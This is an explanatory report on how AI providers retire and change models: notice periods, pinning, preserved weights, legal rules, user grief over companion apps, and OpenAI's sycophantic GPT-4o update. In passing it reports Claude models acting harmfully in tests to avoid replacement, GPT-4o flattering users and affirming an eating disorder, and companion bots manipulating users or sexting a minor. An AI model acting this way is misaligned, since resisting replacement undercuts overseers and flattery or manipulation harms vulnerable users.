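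### What complaints cannot settle

In both episodes, users noticed a real problem before the company's tests detected it. However, the two cases do not show how often such complaints are correct, because a company has less reason to publish an investigation that found nothing.

Chance alone produces many reports that a hosted model has become worse. Suppose a model fails 5% of its tasks, independently of one another, and a million people each give it ten tasks a day. Even if the model never changes, about 11,500 of them will see three or more failures each day. Some will conclude that the model has become worse, and if they post about it, others may start to notice failures they would otherwise have ignored.

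People's expectations can change too. In July 2023, Willison (2023) thought it more likely that users were noticing more of GPT-4's flaws as the novelty wore off than that the model had got worse. Users impressed by a model may also give it harder tasks. In a chat app, a router may send some messages to a different model, so two people can accurately report different quality from the same service on the same day.

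Drift, bad luck and rising expectations can all lead a user to report that the model used to be better. Anthropic said that in both episodes the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. A rise in reports does not show that the model has changed, because publicity also increases their number. Specific examples, such as Thai characters in an English answer, are better evidence of a fault than a general sense of decline. Anthropic said reproducible examples helped it find the problems in 2026.

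To distinguish a changed model from harder prompts or chance, a user needs a few typical prompts and several replies to each, saved before the suspected change. Sending the same prompts again keeps the difficulty constant, and shuffling the old and new replies shows how much of the difference could be chance.

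## Notice periods, version pinning and shutdown dates

Developers who want a model's behavior to stay the same can pin a version, which means requesting a fixed snapshot by name. Pinning works only while the provider still serves that snapshot. Each provider decides how long to serve a snapshot and how much warning to give customers before shutting it down.

### What providers promise developers

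OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, and at least three months for image models and specialized variants, such as versions tuned for chat or coding. Models with "preview" in their names may get only about two weeks, and any of these periods can be shorter if safety or compliance concerns require it. OpenAI emails customers who are using the model, and their software can also look up the shutdown date. Some developers may be able to keep using a model after that date by arranging dedicated capacity.

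Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model (*Model deprecations*), which is less than OpenAI promises. But Anthropic also publishes a tentative date for each active model before which it does not plan to retire it. For Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, that date is November 9, 2027. OpenAI's page has no equivalent for its active models, so a developer choosing a new model has more information about how long an Anthropic model will remain available.

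Cloud companies that offer other companies' models may follow different schedules from the developers. Microsoft's Foundry platform uses Anthropic's dates for Claude, but Google and Amazon set their own for the versions they operate. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft's Azure service promised at least 60 days' notice in 2025 and let customers choose whether each deployment would move to a new default version as soon as there was one, move only when its current version expired, or never move and stop working at retirement. That year, Google promised an email two weeks before it changed the model behind a Gemini API alias ending in "latest".

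Automatic upgrades avoid an outage but risk silent failures, while a deployment that stops usually fails loudly.

### How practice compares with the promises

On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down API access to two GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027. The 92 days' notice is about half of what OpenAI promises for generally available models.

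OpenAI's page does not explain the shorter period, and none of the exceptions clearly fits. These are not preview models, and the page mentions no safety or compliance concern about them. Its examples of specialized variants are models such as gpt-5.1-chat-latest, not ordinary snapshots. OpenAI may have classed the models as specialized anyway, adopted its current rules after giving notice, or broken them.

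Other models got more time. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had given six months' notice for GPT-5.1. It gave the same for GPT-5.3-Codex, which the page lists as a specialized variant that needs only three months. The earlier shutdown of chatgpt-4o-latest, a chat variant of GPT-4o, fits the rules better. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* reported that developers would have about three months before the model left the API in February 2026.

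Anthropic has kept to its minimum notice period of 60 days but now gives little more than that. It gave 181 days' notice for Claude 2 in January 2025 and 189 days' notice for Claude Opus 3 that June. Every retirement it has announced since December 2025 came with 60 to 62 days' notice.

Sixty days is a short time for a team like Verint's, which has many possible replacements to test. But longer notice helps only developers who act on it, and most of the migrations in Kim's study happened after the shutdown date.

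### What pinning leaves open

A pinned snapshot has an end date, and so does any alias that points to it. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, programs that used its dated name began to get errors. So did programs that used the undated alias claude-sonnet-4-5, because Anthropic did not redirect it to Sonnet 5.5.

The interface to a model can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's API version of October 21, 2026, rejects temperature and two other settings that control how much chance affects word choice, and it does so for every model. Programs that request an earlier API version can still use these settings with older models, so a developer who relies on the settings has to pin the API version as well as the snapshot.

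Providers also withdraw the tools that developers use to prepare for a new model. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation tools to close on November 30, 2026, and told customers to move their tests to another product, Promptfoo. It gave almost six months' notice, but the closing date was less than two weeks before it was due to remove GPT-5 and o3 from the API. Developers who waited until the end had to move their tests at the same time as they needed them to prepare for a new model.

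### Why fine-tuned models end with their base

When a provider shuts down a base model, customers who fine-tuned it also lose their fine-tuned versions. Providers often store a customer's fine-tuning as an adapter, a set of additional weights that adjust one particular base model. The adapter does nothing without that model and would make the wrong changes to a different one. Even if the provider kept a complete fine-tuned copy, the customer could use it only while the provider kept running it, because customers of a closed model cannot take the weights elsewhere.

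The October 2026 shutdowns included fine-tuned models. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) listed models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1 and said that fine-tuned versions would be shut down too. Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026) confirmed afterward that OpenAI had carried out the shutdown.

A customer still has the training examples and can use them to fine-tune a newer model, if someone offers fine-tuning for it. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it excluded organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, eight days before the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o shut down.

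Suppose a tutoring company has fine-tuned GPT-4o on 2,000 comments that its teachers wrote on students' work. After January 6, it can no longer train a replacement on OpenAI's platform. It could put some of the comments in a prompt, but it would have to pay for the extra text with every request. It could also fine-tune an open-weight model, but it would have to run that model or pay someone else to run it. In either case, the company would need to check again that the model's comments sound like its teachers.

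### Why old models cost money

To answer quickly, a server has to hold a model's weights in its chips' memory, and chips loaded with one model are not ready to answer requests for another. The chips can process many requests at once, so a popular model's cost is spread over many users. Suppose a model needs eight chips, which can serve 1,000 people at a time. If only 50 people are using it, the company still needs all eight chips, and the cost per person is 20 times as high as at full capacity.

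Staff also have to keep filters and other software working with every model on offer. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) estimates that the cost and complexity of public access grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. When OpenAI announced the removal of o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT, it cited their limited use and its wish to serve newer models better. In an email quoted in the developer-forum thread *Deprecation notice*, it said that an earlier round of API shutdowns would improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler.

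These reasons explain why a company cannot offer every old model to everyone, but not why it would have to end all access on a particular day. Storing a model is cheap, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping the model ready to answer costs much more, but a company can reduce that cost by limiting who may use the model or by charging more. OpenAI's offer of dedicated capacity works this way, though it is of little use to someone with a $20 subscription.

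### How much notice chat users get

OpenAI's six- and three-month minimums apply to the API. In ChatGPT, the notice has ranged from two weeks to three months:

| Model | OpenAI announced its removal | Left or leaves ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | February 13, 2026 | About 3 months |
| GPT-4o | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | May 28, 2026 | June 27, 2026 | 30 days |
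| o3 | May 28, 2026 | August 26, 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-September 2026 | October 14, 2026 | About 4 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | November 23, 2026 | December 23, 2026 | 30 days |

Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports the GPT-5 announcement. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on the same day with far less warning.

Most of these models stay available much longer in the API. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026, but developers can use it until April 2027. GPT-5 and GPT-4o each got roughly ten or eleven more months in the API. A chat user with some technical skill can therefore keep using an old model for a while, although it may behave differently without ChatGPT's instructions and features.

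The GPT-5.5 retirement covered every plan, as well as ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex. The model had been released on April 23 and lasted less than six months, as Дорошенко noted in *OpenAI відправляє GPT-5.5 «на пенсію» через пів року після релізу*. OpenAI offered no legacy access. It told users to move to GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026), a Chinese commentary. Those who chose GPT-5.6 Sol would have to move again 70 days later.

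The commentary's main complaint was about cost. Newer models tend to use more reasoning tokens per request, so people who have to give up a small, cheap model may pay more for the same work. That can be a loss even if the new model gives better answers.

When OpenAI announced the end of GPT-5.6 Sol, it said it usually phases out models that are two generations behind, to free computing power so that more people can use better models, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.2 Sol登陆ChatGPT，GPT-5.6系列将于12月23日退役* (2026). OpenAI did not promise to keep any model for a minimum time.

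Under such a practice, a model's lifespan depends on how often the company releases new ones, not on how long users need to adapt. If a new generation came out every year, each model would last about two years. If one came out every three months, each would last about six months, which is close to the lifespans of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

ChatGPT's menu also offers something like an alias and something like a snapshot. When GPT-6 arrived, users who had selected "Latest" moved to it automatically, while those who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed on that model. On November 21, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still assured users that the GPT-6 rollout would not retire older models they could select. Two days later, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6 Sol as it added GPT-6.2 Sol to the app. The assurance had covered only the GPT-6 rollout, but a user could easily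 have taken it to mean that GPT-5.6 Sol would remain available for longer than a month.

Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that fans of the model called the change painful and considered GPT-6.2 inferior. They complained less than six months after the model's first release, so people can become attached to a model, or build their work around it, quickly. Their complaints do not show that the new model is worse or how many people prefer the old one.

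### Anthropic's preserved models

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore offer an old model again.

Anthropic gave four reasons for trying to reduce the harm of retiring models. Some users value a particular model even when its successor is more capable, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In some safety tests, Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4, for instance, argued for its continued existence in fictional scenarios and misbehaved when it was given no other option. Anthropic hopes that models will be less likely to do this if retirement gives them less to object to. The last and most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that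 matter morally.

Before retiring each model, the company also interviews it about its development and use and records any preferences it expresses about future models, but does not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page for people changing models.

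Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of the Claude app can still use the model, and developers can apply for API access. In its interview, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff review its essays before posting them but do not edit them.

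Anthropic kept Opus 3 available after retiring it because many users loved it and researchers found it interesting. It has not promised to do the same for other models, and by the end of November 2026 it had retired seven more. The stored weights don't help people who depend on those models unless Anthropic serves the models again. It hopes to do so at some point but has set no date. Outsiders cannot check that Anthropic has kept the weights, and its promise to keep them lasts only as long as the company does.

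Anthropic trained the models it interviews, so a calm answer about retirement may only reflect that training. The company acknowledges that the interview setting and the model's trust in Anthropic can also bias the answers. The user-support page is useful whether or not the model had any real preference.

Keeping Opus 3 was also an easier decision than keeping a model with a known flaw. Anthropic considered Opus 3 its most aligned model when it came out and was not trying to correct the traits that people loved. If popularity alone were enough reason to keep a model available, GPT-4o would also stay available, including its flattery.

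A company that keeps a model's old weights after correcting its values can go back to the old version if the correction damages something important. It can also let researchers study the flawed model under controlled conditions without offering it to the public.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot retire the copies other people have downloaded. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams that want to run and customize models on their own hardware. Anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it after OpenAI stops supporting it, and their copy will not change unless they choose to update it.

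If OpenAI found that one of its open-weight models encouraged delusions, it could publish a corrected version and urge people to switch, but it could not correct the copies already in use. Some people would probably keep the old version because they liked how it behaved. Publishing the weights protects users from corrections they do not want, but people harmed by the flaw get no correction unless whoever runs their copy fixes or replaces it.

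Running a large model takes expensive hardware, so many people use open-weight models through a hosting company. The host can still retire or replace a model, and as Gao and colleagues' audit showed, its version may behave differently from the published weights. Unlike users of a closed model, these users can then move to another host or rent hardware to run the model themselves.

### Withdrawals without notice

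A provider cannot always choose when to withdraw a model. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12, 2026. About two weeks later, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the government let Anthropic offer one of them, Claude Mythos 5, to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Anthropic restored both models on July 1.

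Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice could not protect customers from this order. The damage was probably limited, because the models were new and customers had had little time to build on them. The same order against a model that customers had used for a year would have done far more harm. Developers can prepare for such an order by testing a fallback model in advance, ideally from another company, since one order could cover several of a company's models.

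Companies sometimes act just as fast on their own. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automatic monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. Few users could have come to depend on the new version in that time, and the previous one was still available.

If OpenAI decided that a model people had used for months was encouraging delusions, giving six months' notice before shutting it down could mean six more months of harm. Its exception for safety concerns allows a faster shutdown, but its page does not define a safety concern, so customers cannot tell in advance which behaviors might shorten the promised notice. A faster shutdown leaves people who rely on the behavior a company considers dangerous with less protection, which may be right, but it does the same to everyone else who uses the model.

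### What EU consumer law adds

Article 19 of Directive 2019/770, which European Union member states must put into national law, gives consumers some protection when a company changes a digital service supplied over a period of time. This appears to cover chatbot subscriptions. It can also cover free accounts if the company uses the customer's personal data for more than providing the service or meeting legal duties.

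The directive requires a company to keep its service in line with the contract and with what consumers can reasonably expect. Article 19 allows changes beyond what this requires only if the contract permits them and gives a valid reason, the customer pays nothing extra, and the company informs the customer clearly. The directive's introductory text suggests that valid reasons include a growing number of users and other important operational needs. OpenAI's wish to free computing power might well qualify.

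If the change makes the service worse for the customer in more than a minor way, the company also has to explain it reasonably far in advance, in a form the customer can keep, such as an email. The customer can then cancel free of charge within 30 days of receiving the notice or of the change, whichever is later. This right does not apply if the company lets the customer keep the unchanged service at no additional cost. Free legacy access could meet that condition, at least while it lasts.

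For example, someone in Madrid pays for a year of a chatbot in January, and the company retires the model they use in June. If the new model legally counts as significantly worse for them, they can cancel and get a refund for the remaining months. If they pay monthly, the right adds little because they could have canceled anyway. Article 19 doesn't require the company to bring back the old model in either case.

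It is also uncertain how a court would judge a change in a model's character. The introductory text calls for an objective test, based on the purpose of the service and the features normal for services of its type. A customer could easily show that a chatbot no longer reads uploaded files, but would find it harder to show that the chatbot had become colder, or that a measurable difference in tone was more than minor.

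If a value correction stops a model from giving dangerous advice, the company could argue that Article 19's conditions do not apply, because consumers reasonably expect a model not to give such advice and the correction only brings the service up to the required standard. This argument is strong, but it would be weaker for a correction that reduces flattery, which many customers enjoy and some would say they paid for.

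The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession. Companies that build products on a model and freelance writers who use a chatbot for work have to rely on their contracts and the provider's notice policy.

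## Grief and distress when a companion app changes

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI let people have long-running conversations with an AI character that acts as a friend, partner or confidant. When these apps have changed or closed, many users have described what they felt as grief. Advance notice helps these users less than it helps software developers, who can use the time to test a replacement model, because someone who has lost a companion may not want a replacement.

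### How attachment to a companion forms

Attachment grows through self-disclosure, the sharing of private thoughts and feelings. A companion answers at any hour and never reacts with shock, so people may tell it things they have told nobody else. It replies with sympathy, and they tell it more. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) cites studies that followed users over time and found that their relationships with companions deepened in this way, much as human relationships do. Jaime Banks, who studies relationships between people and machines at Syracuse University, says relationships with companions just form a little faster than human ones.

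Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, examined 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. They propose that three features make a chatbot feel like a partner in a relationship. The chatbot responds to what the user has just said, draws on earlier conversations as a shared past, and keeps a stable persona with a name, a way of speaking and apparent feelings. This is their interpretation of the posts, and they did not test whether each feature causes attachment.

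Suppose a security guard talks to a companion called Theo after every night shift. After six months, Theo asks how the guard's sister is recovering and ends every chat with the same bad joke. Then the company updates the model. The new version retains all the facts from earlier chats, including those about the sister, but the joke is gone, and when the guard writes that it was good to talk, Theo recommends calling a friend. The guard may feel that someone else is answering.

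Research on how people judge identity helps explain this reaction. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which someone seemed more like a different person after changes to their morality or personality than after changes to their memories or desires. People judge relatives with degenerative brain diseases in a similar way. A value correction changes dispositions that make up much of a companion's character, so a developer can keep the name, the face and every saved chat and still remove what users recognize as their companion. Small habits matter too. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, one user wanted the old wording, emojis and excited punctuation back, and another considered the character dead after an update.

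The loss is also hard to finish grieving. Psychologists call a loss *ambiguous* when someone is neither fully present nor fully gone, and a companion with a new personality fits that description because the user can still talk to it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read about 800 posts on the endings of such relationships. Many users saw their companion as separate from the company's software, so they believed the real one still existed behind the new restrictions. Those who thought they could get it back tended to keep trying, by pasting in old chats or rebuilding the character on another service. One user called this a "cyclical sequence of pain" and could not stop. Users who considered the loss final more often looked back on the relationship and moved on, although the study's summary table lists repeated repair attempts for them too.

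### Replika in early 2023

Replika gives each user a companion, and roughly half of its users have had a romantic relationship with theirs. Paying subscribers could also engage in erotic role-play. On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order (*Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*) requiring Luka, the US company that runs the app, to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy.

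The Garante's main concern was children. Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns* reported that the app asked new users only for their name, email address and gender, and did not block people who said they were underage. The Garante also objected that the chatbot's replies conflicted with the protection that minors and vulnerable people should receive. Luka had 20 days to explain what it had done to comply, or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

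According to De Freitas and colleagues, Luka responded by strengthening its age checks and removing erotic role-play worldwide, although the order covered only Italy. Paying adults lost the feature without warning. Companions that had joined in with sexual messages now replied "let's change the subject", and users did not know why or how long this would last. Many described feeling suddenly rejected and heartbroken, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The change also seems to have affected more than erotic role-play, because people with free accounts, who had no access to that feature, reported that their companions' personalities had changed.

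On March 24, seven weeks after the order became public, Luka let people who had signed up before February 1 return to the earlier version, which included erotic role-play. Luka's chief executive said the only way to make up for the loss was to give users their partners back exactly as they had been.

Luka limited this legacy access to existing users, so the old behavior returned only for people who might already depend on it. But this may also have restored sexual content to minors who had joined before the cutoff. Luka had earlier removed this content for adults worldwide without fully solving the problem of keeping children out. The European Data Protection Board's *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot "Replika"* reports that the Garante later fined Luka €5 million and found that its age checks still had several deficiencies.

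### What De Freitas and colleagues measured

De Freitas and colleagues ran five studies of how people relate to AI companions and how they react when those companions change. For the first study, they recruited 101 people from Replika communities on Reddit and asked them to rate eight relationships for closeness, satisfaction and support. Participants rated Replika above a close friend on all three, and only a close family member scored higher. Participants felt about as close to their colleagues as to apps and brands, so they may have been more solitary than most people.

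In another survey, 120 Replika users imagined that various things had ceased to exist, then rated statements such as "I would mourn the loss" for each one. On a 100-point scale, the average mourning rating was 75 for a pet, 64 for Replika and 47 for a favorite brand. Participants expected to be about as disappointed by losing their favorite app as by losing Replika, but they expected to mourn Replika more. This suggests the mourning questions measured something other than annoyance at losing a good product. The average age was 31 in the first survey and 52 in this one, so the two samples cannot both be representative of Replika's users.

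The team also analyzed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023, around the time of the real change. After February 3, negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141. People were posting four times as much overall, so the share of negative posts is a better measure. It rose from about 25% to 38%. No similar rise occurred at the same time in 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023.

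Posts with phrases that suggested mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", increased from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of posts to 0.65%. Posts that mentioned a refund increased from 3 to 321, which the researchers take as a sign that users valued the product less (*devaluation*). They also read 100 posts that software had classified as sad. In 60 of these, the writer linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and in 40 to losing it entirely.

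These figures cannot isolate the effect of removing erotic role-play. The Italian order also became public on February 3, and Luka may have adjusted its filters several times afterward. Users were reading one another's posts, which could have spread both the distress and the language they used to describe it.

To test cause and effect, the researchers asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion was unchanged, and others that it had become cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could return to the old version. These are the average mourning scores:

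| Imagined update | No way back | Way back offered |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion became cold | 51 | 39 |

Offering people a way back to the original companion reduced mourning when the companion had turned cold, but mourning stayed far above the level for an unchanged companion. When the companion had not changed, the offer increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. The results are consistent with the idea that people mourn because they feel the original companion is gone. That feeling was also associated with valuing the app less.

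Even an improvement can cause users to mourn. In the last study, 302 users each imagined one of three updates. Mourning averaged 14 when the companion stayed the same, 21 when it became better at understanding language, and 40 when it became able to talk with over 8,000 other people at once and be in love with more than 600 of them. Participants agreed that the third version was technically more capable.

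De Freitas and colleagues present their findings as causal evidence that updates can damage mental health, but their experiments support a narrower claim. Participants predicted how they would feel about an imagined change, and the researchers measured mourning and devaluation rather than mental health. The mental health evidence comes from the Reddit posts, which cannot establish causation.

### The Soulmate shutdown

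Soulmate AI, a smaller companion app, shut down in September 2023. Its users knew in advance and had a chance to say goodbye. Banks noticed them discussing the closure online and, as Scientific American reported, got her university's ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours. She then surveyed about 60 of the app's users.

Users understood the loss as the end of a piece of technology, the breakup of a relationship, or a literal death, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary of Banks's findings. Many described losing a person, either actually or metaphorically, according to Syracuse University, and some said they had lost a close friend or the love of their life. A few were only disappointed. The users Banks spoke to knew that the chatbot was not a person, but they considered their feelings about the connection real.

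Many users coped by supporting one another in online forums, and some held digital funerals. Banks argues that people need such support because friends and family who would comfort someone after a death may not recognize this as a loss.

Soulmate's closure helps show what causes the grief, although it was not a value correction. Replika's users lost a companion without warning and felt that it had rejected them. Some of Soulmate's users still grieved deeply, even though they were warned and were not rejected. Their chance to say goodbye may have helped, but Banks had no comparison group that lost the same app without notice.

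### Character.AI's cutoff for under-18s

Character.AI hosts more than 10 million user-created characters and has been especially popular with teenagers. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a long romantic and sexual relationship with one of the company's chatbots. His mother sued the company late that year. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, reported that several more families sued and that Character.AI settled the cases in 2026 for an undisclosed amount. Because the cases settled, no trial determined what role the chatbots had played.

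The boy had also lost access to the chatbot. According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* (2025), he became despondent after his mother took away his phone as punishment for his misbehavior at school, and she later interpreted his state as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. If she was right, both the relationship and its sudden interruption contributed to his distress, so a company that ends such relationships for every young user may cause distress even if the relationships were themselves harmful.

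On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). Until then, it limited their chats, starting at two hours a day. It also consulted experts on teenagers' online safety and gave users lists of mental health resources and other forums for teenagers. Young users could keep their accounts and use more limited features such as "Stories".

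Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the ban but warned that some teenagers might feel as if a best friend or boyfriend had died. She told KQED that some suicidal behavior had followed sudden losses like this, and asked California's public health department to alert parents. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI products for children, wanted hours to be reduced more slowly and clinicians to directly help those in distress.

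Researchers know about the results mostly from posts and interviews. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, quotes a teenager who cried for days and another who spoke of losing the memories made with the bots. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, some users supported protection from sexual content but objected to losing everything else. One had used an app to manage their mental health and could no longer do so because they were a minor. The posts also show why a company might act, as one user described a bot that continued with sexual role-play after the user said they were underage.

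None of these sources measured young users' mental health before and after the cutoff, so they cannot show whether it did more good than harm. Some minors may have kept access. Character.AI planned to identify minors with its own software and outside age-checking tools, but *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the company's enforcement as weak and reports anecdotal evidence that young people still get in. A teenager who lies about their age to keep a companion loses whatever protections the company provides for minors.

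Adult users later had reason to worry about losing their companions too. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In December, a buyer won the app, brand and AI models at auction. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the platform would continue under its new owner, but this does not guarantee that the characters will stay the same.

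The sale also raised the question of who would own the chat histories. The histories record a companion's shared past with a user but are also intimate records that a bankrupt company can try to sell. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported before the auction that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of users' chats, including those from minors' accounts.

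### How strong the evidence is

The studies show that some people grieve intensely when a companion changes, but not how many. People who join a Replika forum and answer a survey about losing Replika are likely to be more attached than the average user. The 12,793 posts came from 3,784 people, or about 0.15% of the app's 2.5 million active users, a figure given by De Freitas and colleagues. The other users may have been untroubled, or too upset or embarrassed to post.

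Counts based on automatic classification also need care. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report over 80,000 posts about the end of a relationship with an AI companion. But when they tested their classifier on 500 posts, people judged that 27 of the 68 it selected were not about endings. They also counted endings that users chose. Namvarpour and colleagues used software to estimate users' ages from clues such as mentions of school or parents, and did not verify the estimates.

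The studies cover only short periods. The Reddit data on Replika end in February 2023, when posts were still more negative than before the change and Luka had not yet restored the old version. The data therefore cannot show how long the distress lasted or whether the restoration relieved it. Banks surveyed Soulmate's users around the time of the shutdown. For *Tinged with Heartbreak*, Hollis (2026) corresponded from May to October with an autistic woman who lost her Replika companion to a faulty update, but a single case cannot show what usually happens.

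No study here used clinical assessments to test whether a change caused depression or another lasting disorder. Someone who posts "I want to die" may be in crisis, using a figure of speech, or suffering from an illness that began years earlier. De Freitas and colleagues read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects. Only 34 explicitly described the writer's struggles, though 32 of those writers blamed changes in their companion. Even rare crises matter when millions of people use a product, but a company planning a correction cannot estimate from this evidence how many to expect.

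### Real loss or unhealthy dependence

Banks treats the grief as a response to a real loss. People lose a source of comfort, a daily routine and a record of private conversations, whether or not the chatbot has feelings. Some of the benefits also appear to be real, as De Freitas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI companions reduced loneliness. Someone whose companion had helped them through a bereavement or a period of isolation would have good reason to miss it. Telling them it was only software would not ease their grief and would leave them with less support.

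The grief can also be a sign that the product encouraged dependence. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes research co-authored by De Freitas on how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. Many apps used emotionally manipulative replies to keep users talking, and some users then engaged up to 14 times as much after their goodbye. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, one user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, and another kept paying because losing access felt unbearable. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that companion apps exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into something to sell.

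Strong grief doesn't show whether a companion was good or bad for a user, because people mourn harmful relationships as well as good ones. How the user lived before the change is better evidence. One user in the teenage posts had given up sleep, schoolwork and contact with other people to use a chatbot almost every day. Another had practiced romantic conversations with one and then found the confidence to speak to a crush. Both might be heartbroken if the companion disappeared, but only the first was clearly losing other parts of life to it.

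A user can suffer a real loss and also be unhealthily dependent, which complicates the argument that companies should ignore protests from dependent users. A company that encouraged the dependence has more responsibility for how the relationship ends, as Torney argued when he accused Character.AI of "pulling the plug" without supporting the young people affected. That responsibility is a reason to end the relationship carefully, but it doesn't justify keeping a product that harms people.

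Sixth Tone reported that Chinese government rules in force from July 15, 2026, ban services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". Alibaba's Qwen shut down its companions that day, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move theirs to a sister app. Comparing the two groups of users could help show whether extra time reduces the distress, a question the Replika, Soulmate and Character.AI cases don't answer.

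## How OpenAI corrected flattery in GPT-4o and then withdrew the model

GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, but some people grew attached to it much as Replika's users did to their companions. It also tended to flatter users. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made the flattery worse. It later replaced GPT-4o, brought it back, sent sensitive conversations to other models, and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

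### The April 2025 update

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and kept retraining it under the same name. The version it released on April 24 and 25, 2025, was noticeably more sycophantic than the one before. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions, none of which the company had intended. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

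The flattery came partly from the way OpenAI scored the model's replies during training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

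A simplified score shows how an extra signal can change what a model learns:

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{thumbs}}$$

$R_{\text{main}}$ is the score from the main signal, $R_{\text{thumbs}}$ is the score from user feedback, and $w$ is the weight on that feedback. As an invented example, suppose someone shares a weak poem. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a gushing reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank reply has the higher total as long as $w$ is below one third. Above that, training favors the gushing reply, even though the frank reply still scores higher on the main signal. OpenAI believes its changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

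The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have led the model to flatter users.

### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI's automated tests of skills and behavior generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers who chatted with the model before release said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had no release test for it.

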